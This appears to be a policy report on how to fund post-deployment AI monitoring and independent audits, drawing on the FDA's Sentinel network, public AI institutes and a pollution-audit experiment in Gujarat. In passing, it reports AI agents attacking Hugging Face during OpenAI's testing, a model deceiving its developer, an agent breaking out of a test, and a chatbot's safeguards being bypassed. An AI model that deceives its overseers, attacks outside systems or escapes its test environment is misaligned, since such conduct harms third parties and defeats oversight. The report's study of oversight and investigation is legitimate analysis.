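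**Member dues** work well for sharing information that members want for their own protection. Banks pay for FS-ISAC, which circulates warnings about attacks on financial companies. Several large AI developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and flaws in their systems. Members can also speak more freely in a closed group.

But the organisations that most need help may not be able to afford to join. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns American state and local governments about cyberattacks, lost its federal support in September 2025 and began to charge for membership. A large state can pay the fee, but a small town may have to choose between it and part of a technician's salary. If the town leaves, other members lose its reports. Members also have little reason to fund the study of harm to outsiders,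 such as children who get the wrong dose of medicine.

**Philanthropy** can pay for neglected subjects like this one. It let people start collecting reports of AI incidents years before any legislature required them, and a charity can publish cases that embarrass companies. But donors often prefer to start new projects, while a registry becomes more valuable with age. If a grant ends after three years, the registry loses its editors just as researchers have enough entries to look for trends. A donor with investments in AI companies might also have a conflict of interest, even if the donor never interferes with the registry.

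For AI, the most reliable combination would probably be for public money to fund the common numbers and the published list, members' exchanges to handle sensitive warnings, and grants to fund experiments. The public part should have a separate budget for analysis that grows with the number of entries, and it should publish the size and age of its backlog. From at least March to July 2025, the NVD's public dashboard gave wrong figures for the status of entries, so people who relied on the NVD couldn't easily see how far behind it was.

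### Sharing the states' reports

A September 2026 proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, would have states share their AI incident reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. State regulators license many financial companies through one such platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which lets a company operating in twenty states file most of its paperwork in one place.

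The idea would spare states from building and protecting a new system for a small number of very sensitive reports. New York's AI office already belongs to a financial regulator. A developer could file once, and the incident could have one number across all states. If California's and New York's offices each received a report of a model deceiving its developer, someone could notice the similarity even if the models came from different companies.

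The law is a bigger obstacle to sharing reports between states than the technology. California's reports go to an emergency agency, not a financial regulator. SB 53 lets that agency pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether that phrase includes an office in New York. States would also have to agree on a common form, since their deadlines differ, and on how to protect reports shared across state lines. A weak confidentiality rule in one state could expose what a developer had told another.

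The platform also would not collect anything the laws leave out, so hospitals and banks would still have nowhere to send near misses. The public would see no more than before unless the states agreed to publish a shared list. The proposal would help avoid duplicate filing systems, but it is a poor substitute for a registry like CVE.

It would also need its own funding. Fees from mortgage lenders and other financial companies help fund the licensing system, and those companies could reasonably object to paying for reports about AI. The states could charge AI developers for using the platform, but somebody would still have to pay an analyst to compare the reports. New York's levy might not cover that work, because it pays for administering New York's Act, and a developer could dispute a bill for reading California's reports.

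## Monitoring funded from taxes

A national government could pay an analyst to compare the reports from every state, without disputes over whose levy should cover the work. The government could also order companies to hand over information, which a registry or a membership organization can't do.

### The case for a government monitor

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should do some of this monitoring themselves and encourage others to do more. It proposes linking records of who uses AI, and for what, with records of incidents, and using the combined evidence to choose remedies.

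Incident counts are hard to interpret without usage data. Suppose one tool for screening job applications draws 40 complaints and another draws 10. If the first handled four million applications and the second 100,000, the second has ten times the complaint rate, but the first would look worse in an incident database. Usage data could also show that many employers rely on the same tool, in which case an applicant it wrongly rejects once may be rejected by all of them.

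Companies have little reason to publish this information, and outside researchers mostly have to work from public sources. A government can require reports, receive them as a neutral party and make sure somebody acts on them. A club of developers could also link the data by pooling its logs, but it would have no hospital or bank records and no power over a developer that refused to join. Stein and colleagues claim only that governments seem best placed to lead.

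Evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action.

### How Sentinel searches medical records

The most developed example is Sentinel, the network that Congress told the FDA to build in 2007, after Vioxx. Until then the agency had relied mainly on passive surveillance, waiting for doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects. That works well for unusual events. If a healthy 25-year-old's liver fails a week after starting a new drug, the doctor will probably suspect the drug. But if a 70-year-old smoker has a heart attack, the doctor has no reason to look for another cause and probably won't report it. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug.

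Sentinel is a form of active surveillance, which searches data for signs of harm. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, but each arranges a copy in the same format, with the same codes for drugs, diagnoses and dates. When the FDA has a question, it sends every organisation the same program. Each runs it on its own records and returns summary results, which the FDA combines.

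Suppose 200,000 people take one painkiller and 200,000 similar people take another. In a year the first group has 1,000 heart attacks and the second has 700. No single doctor would notice the extra 300, but a search across the network would reveal them.

The 2007 law set a target of 100 million people by July 2012, which Sentinel's pilot version met. A newer part of the network links insurance claims to electronic health records for more than 25 million people, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December meeting with drug companies. The link is useful because a claim shows only that a patient had a blood test, while the health record shows the result.

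Pradaxa, a blood thinner approved in 2010, shows this method's strength and weakness. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, perhaps because doctors were watching a new drug closely and no longer bothered to report bleeding caused by warfarin, the old one. In 2012 a search of the pilot network found that new users of Pradaxa did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Two years later, a larger FDA study of Medicare patients used more sophisticated methods and found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with Pradaxa, but fewer strokes and deaths. People who get a new drug often differ from those who get an old one, and a quick search may not fully correct for that.

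### What Sentinel has achieved and what it costs

The FDA told the companies that Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016. The analyses contributed to 12 drug label changes, four public safety warnings and one withdrawal, among other decisions. A related programme for vaccines and other biological products contributed 19 studies to regulatory decisions between 2022 and 2025, and two of those studies helped to change labels.

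Sentinel's 784 analyses contributed to only twelve label changes, but analyses are also useful when they show that a feared side effect is absent, and Sentinel helped the FDA lift special safety restrictions in two cases. The FDA mostly uses the network to check for side effects that someone already suspects. It described searches for unsuspected side effects as routine, but had run them on only eight products. The data is also limited because insurance claims are made for billing, so they leave out most medicines bought without a prescription and often don't show who smokes.

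Taxes and industry fees both pay for the FDA's Sentinel network, but the split is not clear. At a meeting, FDA officials reviewed the network's fee funding but were still discussing internally whether to disclose its total funding or the part that came from appropriations. They asked to keep the yearly fee funding for operations and to use some of it for ten staff, who would run analyses that contractors run now. They did not ask to renew $14 million for projects on drug safety in pregnancy or $2.25 million for methods of detecting bias, because that work was ending.

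Sentinel shows that a public body can run this kind of monitoring, but it isn't funded by taxes alone. The FDA as a whole is also coming to rely more on industry fees. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* reports that between fiscal 2021 and 2026 the agency's appropriations grew by about 2%, while its income from industry fees grew by more than 30%.

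### What an AI version would need

Sentinel's design would suit the twelve hospitals well. Each would keep its own prescriptions and record the child's weight, the dose the assistant suggested, the dose the pharmacist approved and the version of the assistant. A public monitor would send all twelve the same program, which would count suggested doses that were about 2.2 times too high. Suppose there is normally one such error a month across all the hospitals, and after the update there are 13. The probability of 13 or more by chance is less than one in ten billion, so the monitor would detect the fault within a month.

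The monitor would also need usage data from developers. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with the number of users, the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how often a system uses tools such as a web browser. This data shows how people use AI systems but not whether harm results. Evidence of harm is mostly in the records of hospitals, banks and employers, so the monitor would need access to those too.

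In one respect, privacy is harder to protect in AI monitoring than in drug safety monitoring, because people type almost anything into a chatbot. It helps to leave the records where they are, anonymise the analysis, and ask users to donate their conversations. But protecting privacy can hide faults. Health researchers often suppress small counts, since "one child in this hospital" may identify the child. If each hospital withheld any count below 11, all twelve would report nothing and the monitor would miss the error. Encryption methods that reveal only the total would solve this, at some extra cost.

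The monitor would also need common definitions, since it can't combine records from organisations that count errors differently. Sentinel could build on diagnosis codes that doctors and insurers already used, but there are no such codes for harmful advice or unfair rejections by AI systems.

Finally, the monitor would need **legal power to demand data**. Voluntary requests are faster and more flexible, but the companies that answer them may not be typical. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. The EU has gone further with AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and order corrections. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum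 fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But these powers apply to the models' providers, so they would not give a monitor access to a hospital's dosing records.

Companies reasonably fear revealing commercial secrets, since usage figures broken down by industry could show a rival where to sell. But Stein and colleagues warn that when governments have promised full confidentiality, commercial interests have come into conflict with public safety. A monitor could keep each company's figures secret and still publish the faults it finds.

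Tax-funded monitoring would be expensive. If 200 hospitals, banks and employers each needed $300,000 a year to keep their records in a common format, that would cost $60 million a year, on top of the monitor's own staff costs.

### What three public bodies have now

The UK, the US and the EU each have a public body that examines advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its own budget and staffing. The American figures come from an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the European staff numbers come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

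| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of a larger Commission department's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
| Main work | Testing models and researching risks and remedies | Evaluating models' abilities and safety | Enforcing the AI Act |
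| Access to companies' data | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for general-purpose models |

The American body recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Very little of this money seems to go to monitoring deployed systems, although none of the three publishes a figure. The British institute tests models before and after launch, but even the later tests don't record actual harm. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American centre has a role in the administration's plans for testing systems before deployment.

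The EU AI Office comes closest to a monitor because it supervises companies whose models are already on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 people. If each costs €150,000 a year, the unit costs about €5.4 million a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

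A US House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation. The committee also approved a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, which is closer to monitoring than most of the centre's work.

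### Yearly budgets and slow hiring

Sentinel became fully operational in 2016, nine years after the 2007 law. A project that long is difficult to run on one-year appropriations, and the CVE programme nearly lost its contract under a similar arrangement.

American budgets are often late as well. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) covers the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, but was still a committee draft on 12 November. When Congress passes a stopgap law to cover the delay, agencies usually have to keep to the previous year's spending and can't start new projects. Even a budget passed on time may provide less than it seems to. For fiscal 2026, Congress set a minimum of $55 million for AI research at NIST but only a maximum, $10 million, for the centre's share of it, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26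 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

Money doesn't guarantee staff, either. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that employees of the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there. The salary is good for a public servant, but the institute depends on people who are willing to earn less for a few years. The EU's office has had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that when the office had just over 125 staff, it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It later had 140 staff, well short of the 160 that the plan implied.

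An organization that monitors deployed systems might find it slightly easier to recruit, because much of its work would need statisticians and auditors rather than the few hundred people who can probe a frontier model.

### Political direction and openness

A tax-funded monitor has no fees to lose if it offends a developer, but ministers or a president can still influence it. The American centre lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving NIST's director to run the centre as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

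Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. In August, Congress began asking why. In November, the centre invited comments on a draft about how to run evaluations, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but such advice cannot replace the results of evaluations.

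Britain's institute is also close to the government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and government agencies. Some secrecy is sensible because the institute tests whether chatbots can be made to explain how to make anthrax, but that reason would rarely justify withholding details of a fault in a prescribing assistant.

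Public funding allows a monitor to be open, but a legislature has to require it to be. The law could make the monitor publish its findings by a deadline, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, and give its director a fixed term. Funding the monitor for several years at a time would also help.

A tax-funded monitor can still depend partly on the companies. The British institute has no regulatory power, so it can see models before release only if their developers agree. A separate British laboratory for AI and biological threats will get £100 million of public money, plus up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those credits may be good value for taxpayers, but a monitor that accepted such a gift would risk losing it by criticising the donors.

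### Will companies do less if the state does more?

Public money may replace private spending instead of adding to it, an effect economists call crowding out. In the earlier example of ten developers, a developer acting alone paid for monitoring until the total reached $1 million. If the government contributes $600,000, the developer needs to add only $400,000 to reach the same total. If the developers have formed a club that spends $100 million, a government grant of $100 million also buys no extra monitoring, because the club can stop paying. Taxpayers would have to provide the full $400 million to reach the best total.

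In drug safety, for example, the law lets the FDA order a company to study an approved drug's safety only if reports of side effects and Sentinel's searches would not be sufficient. At the December meeting, industry representatives said they expected the FDA to find Sentinel sufficient more often as the system matured, allowing it to replace studies that companies would otherwise have to run.

That would save the companies money and might not leave patients worse off. Searching existing records can be quicker and cheaper than running a new study, and companies have finished many of their required studies late. The danger is greater where the company does the work better than the state. An AI developer, for example, can block a fraudster's account within minutes, while a public monitor would see only a pattern in last month's data.

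Testing by public institutes could also lead developers to employ fewer testers of their own, because it gives them expert help without their paying for it. The British institute's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. They pass such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. It is unknown whether any developer has cut its own testing staff in response. The simplest protection is to keep each developer's legal duty to monitor its own systems and have the public body make the comparisons that no company can.

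### Free riding between countries

A published warning is as useful in Canada as in Britain, so countries can free ride on one another much as companies do. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the US to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. British taxpayers paid for work that protected people in many other countries.

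As with companies, the country with the most to gain from an investigation may end up paying for it while the others get the results free. The US centre gets about an eighth as much as the British institute, although the US would be expected to spend the most because it has a large economy and many of the leading developers. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all set up similar bodies. One reason countries pay anyway is that an institute brings benefits they don't have to share, such as early access to models and experts who can advise their own ministers. These benefits weaken the incentive to free ride, but they also encourage each country to repeat the same tests on the same models, while nobody pays for the less prestigious work of collecting reports of near misses from hospitals.

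Countries can pool the cost, as the EU's 27 members do through the AI Office. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed up (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If the body cost $66 million a year, split equally among the 22 countries, each would pay $3 million, less than a third of what the US now spends on its own small centre. The EU backs the plan, but the US opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

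A country that did not join would still benefit from everything the body published. Access to data is the larger difficulty. Without American support, the body would have to ask American developers for their records or rely on members with legal powers over companies that sell in their markets, as the EU has.

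## Who should pay outside auditors and investigators

Private auditors, like an international body without legal powers, can examine a developer's systems only on terms the developer accepts. They may also depend on the developer's money.

Who bears the cost of an outside investigation is a separate decision from who chooses the investigator, pays them directly and can hire someone else next time. A developer could fund a $200,000 audit by hiring an auditor itself or by giving the money to a regulator that picks one. The developer spends the same amount either way, but only an auditor it hired can lose a client by finding problems.

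Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $30,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for another five years. If reporting a serious fault creates a 50% chance that the client will switch auditors, an honest report costs the auditor $75,000 on average. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a 2% chance that somebody will find out, which would cost $1 million in lawsuits and lost business, or $20,000 on average. Hiding the fault is therefore more profitable. If a regulator assigns the auditors, an honest report no longer carries the average loss of $75,000. Reporting the fault is then more profitable than hiding it, unless the client offers a bribe of more than $20,000.

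Accounting has the same problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. But one scandal can't show how often auditors slant their reports, or whether paying them differently would help.

### An experiment with factory auditors

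The best evidence on both points comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. Until the experiment, every plant chose and paid its own auditor.

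Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. This was despite rules that already looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

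The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
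- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Checking even one reading in five is a deterrent. If an auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and the checks are independent, a college has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the false readings.

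Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants emitted more dust from their boilers than the law allowed, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

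Under the new system, these false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors can't explain the whole change, because some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. Some misreporting probably continued, since a suspicious number of dust readings still fell just under the limit.

The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator generally saved its harshest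 penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which parts of the reform worked

Random assignment, payment from the pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks began together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. The researchers also argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and continue to invent readings. If there were checks but no random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover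 the cost of the measurements would have a reason to skip them.

The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. The pollution that auditors in the new system reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison.

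The experiment also shifted the cost of audits from the plants to a pool of money raised for the study. This probably matters little for the auditors' honesty, since a plant that had to pay into the pool would have no more power to replace its auditor than one that paid nothing. But the experiment didn't test a pool funded by the plants.

The study was also too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked. Gujarat's regulator was still persuaded enough to change its rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* dates the new rules on random assignment to 2015, and its *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says they also require repeat checks.

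AI auditors would be harder to check in this way. Chimney smoke has a legal limit, and a second team can measure it with the same instruments. Some AI audits could be checked similarly. If an auditor counted the doses that pharmacists overrode at the twelve hospitals, a second team could recount a fifth of the records. But two competent teams might honestly disagree about why an agent broke out of a test, and they couldn't settle the question with a measurement.

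There are also fewer investigators to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can investigate the most advanced AI models, and several of them already work with the developers. If it takes months to learn how a developer's systems work, changing investigators every year would waste much of the budget. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

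### METR's unpaid investigation at OpenAI

An investigator who refuses a company's money can still depend on the company. In July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack happened during internal testing, not in a customer product, although a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has also released to the public. The inquiry is therefore evidence about how companies and investigators agree on terms, not about how well anyone monitors products in use.

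Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid no fee, in line with METR's usual policy. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly because they had far too many records to read themselves.

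If all three investigators were on site throughout, the credits came to about $22,000 per person per day, while an experienced investigator might cost $1,500 a day. A charity that could easily afford the salaries might therefore not be able to afford the analysis.

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model.

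This was much less than METR considers ideal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search its training data. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could disclose the general scope and terms. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they noted in the report.

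Critics replied that nobody should call this an independent investigation, because OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed the questions in advance and held the right to redact, and it could decline to invite the same people back after the next incident. Some also objected to the investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) makes a related point about the free credits, which paid for analysis by a model from the same family as the attackers. Other readers thought the inquiry was much better than OpenAI's account alone, and noted that the company had twice let the investigators return for more data.

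METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its team had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of the team's decisions while it was drafting the report and negotiating cuts to it. The team stood by its substantive claims and welcomed OpenAI's cooperation as a strong precedent.

There is no sign that the investigators reported anything false. But the fear of losing access can influence an unpaid investigator much as the fear of losing a client influences a paid one. Limits on scope can also protect a company even when no one distorts the findings, because investigators can't criticise safeguards in their report that they agreed not to assess.

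METR accepted similar conditions later in the year, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know they can't check much of its reasoning, but they still have to trust its conclusions.

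### The trouble with free credits

Donated access to models also has a practical drawback. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explained that its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages. Because METR wasn't paying for the credits, there was no natural limit on spending, and at the time it couldn't set one on that key. The attackers used only models that were already public, and METR believes they got no sensitive information.

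A paying customer would probably have noticed a bill of that size sooner. But making investigators pay full price would leave the work to those with very rich backers. It would be better if the law required developers to give a fixed amount of access to any investigator a regulator assigns, with a spending limit and a record of use. The developer would still pay, but it couldn't withdraw the credits after an unwelcome finding. A fund could also buy the credits from the developer at an agreed price.

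### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed such a fund in July 2025, though theirs would cover assessments of general-purpose AI, not only monitoring after release. Large AI companies would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

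Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The proposal gives a range of $19 billion to $100 billion for leading companies' capital spending, so the contributions would be:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The proposal rounds these per-company amounts to between $10 million and $50 million and compares them with the average fee that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pay their financial auditors. The real contributions could be lower, because the $19 billion to $100 billion appears to cover all capital spending. A company that spent only $40 billion of its $100 billion on general-purpose AI would owe $20 million.

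Even so, three companies contributing $50 million, $20 million and $10 million would give the fund $80 million a year. That would pay for 100 investigations a year if each used $400,000 in credits and cost another $400,000 in staff time and overheads. Finding enough qualified investigators would then be a bigger obstacle than money.

The proposal's historical model is the German inspection organisation TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI developer has less reason to pay for finding harm that falls on strangers than a boiler owner had to protect their own building and workers.

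The fund's main weakness is that it would be voluntary. A company that disliked the results could not dismiss the assessor, but it could leave the fund. If the largest contributor in the example withdrew, the fund would lose $50 million of its $80 million. Its managers would know this when choosing assessors and deciding how much to publish. A compulsory charge would remove this threat, but basing it on capital spending would cause the usual problems with developers that rent their computers.

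### California's new rules for verifiers

California has chosen to certify outside verifiers and let companies keep hiring them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a related bill, AB 1405, into law on 9 September 2026. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says that it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary system.

The final text of California's *SB 813*, reproduced on GovBuddy, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems and models. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance because of a conflict of interest. The law itself appropriates no money for this work.

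The company being assessed may pay the verifier "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the results, and the verifier must remain free from the company's control. Each verifier must also report every year on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier.

These rules prohibit a company from paying only for a favourable report, but they don't remove the more common pressure on a verifier to keep its client. A verifier that earns $500,000 this year regardless of its findings can still lose next year's contract because of them. Gujarat's old system also had certification and penalties for false reports, and it limited auditors to three years with each client, which SB 813 does not do.

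Market rates offer little protection either. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. If a thorough assessment of a model costs $400,000, a superficial one costs $100,000, and both produce similar-looking certificates, many companies will buy the cheaper one. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum standard of work and repeating some assessments, but the law doesn't require it to repeat any.

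Lawmakers did drop a feature that would have made the pressure worse. An earlier version would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A developer for whom that protection was worth $50 million would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

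AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed them because California would be writing its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

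A register could be useful if the state later decides to assign auditors, since officials could choose from it. Until then, companies can decide whether to seek a certificate and which verifier to use.

### Comparing the arrangements

The four main ways to pay an outside investigator leave companies with different kinds of influence.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the investigator | How a company could still apply pressure |
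|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The company | The company | Hire someone else next time |
| Pooled payment | Companies in the pool | The fund's managers | Leave the pool or lobby its managers |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies or taxpayers | The regulator | Lobby the regulator or bribe the investigator |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors or the investigators themselves | Refuse access or limit the scope |

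Direct payment by the company is good enough when it mainly wants to find its own faults. A developer that hires hackers to test its defences gains nothing from a flattering report. Direct payment is also quick, and the company can share secrets under an ordinary contract. But when regulators or customers rely on the same report, the company may care more about whether it is favourable than whether it is accurate.

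Philanthropy suits work that no company would commission, such as an investigation of harm to people who aren't customers. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient for a large system of assessments. Donor funding also can't make a developer open its records to an investigator, as METR's experience illustrates.

Companies have the least control when a regulator assigns their auditors, provided the regulator can also demand access. This need not cost taxpayers much, because the companies can pay. If 50 companies each paid $200,000 for an assigned audit, the total would be $10 million. Repeating ten of the audits at half the price would add $1 million, or $20,000 per company. Companies could still influence the regulator, as drug companies can when they negotiate the FDA's fees and targets. Publishing the list of eligible auditors and drawing names at random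 would make favouritism harder.

For legally required audits, the evidence from Gujarat favours both paying auditors from a pooled fund and assigning them to companies. Pooling alone would not be enough if each company could still choose its auditor, because the auditor with a reputation for leniency would get the most work even though no company paid it directly.

The regulator should also decide what auditors examine. If the seller of the prescribing assistant hired an auditor, the seller might ask only whether the software calculates the correct dose from the weight it receives. The auditor could truthfully answer yes, because the fault occurs before the calculation, when pounds are read as kilograms. An investigator assigned by the regulator, with authority to examine the pharmacists' corrections as well, would be much more likely to find it.

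## Models and software with no seller to charge

A regulator can assign an auditor to the company that sells a prescribing assistant and bill that company. But if the twelve hospitals instead downloaded an open-weight model, adapted it and ran it on their own computers, there would be no seller to bill. The model's developer would see none of the prescriptions, might earn nothing from them, and might be in a country where the regulator has no power to collect.

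The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls an open-weight model "fully open-source" only if its developer also releases the code and training data.

### Use that leaves no sales record

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that these models are already widely used across the economy, but that much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

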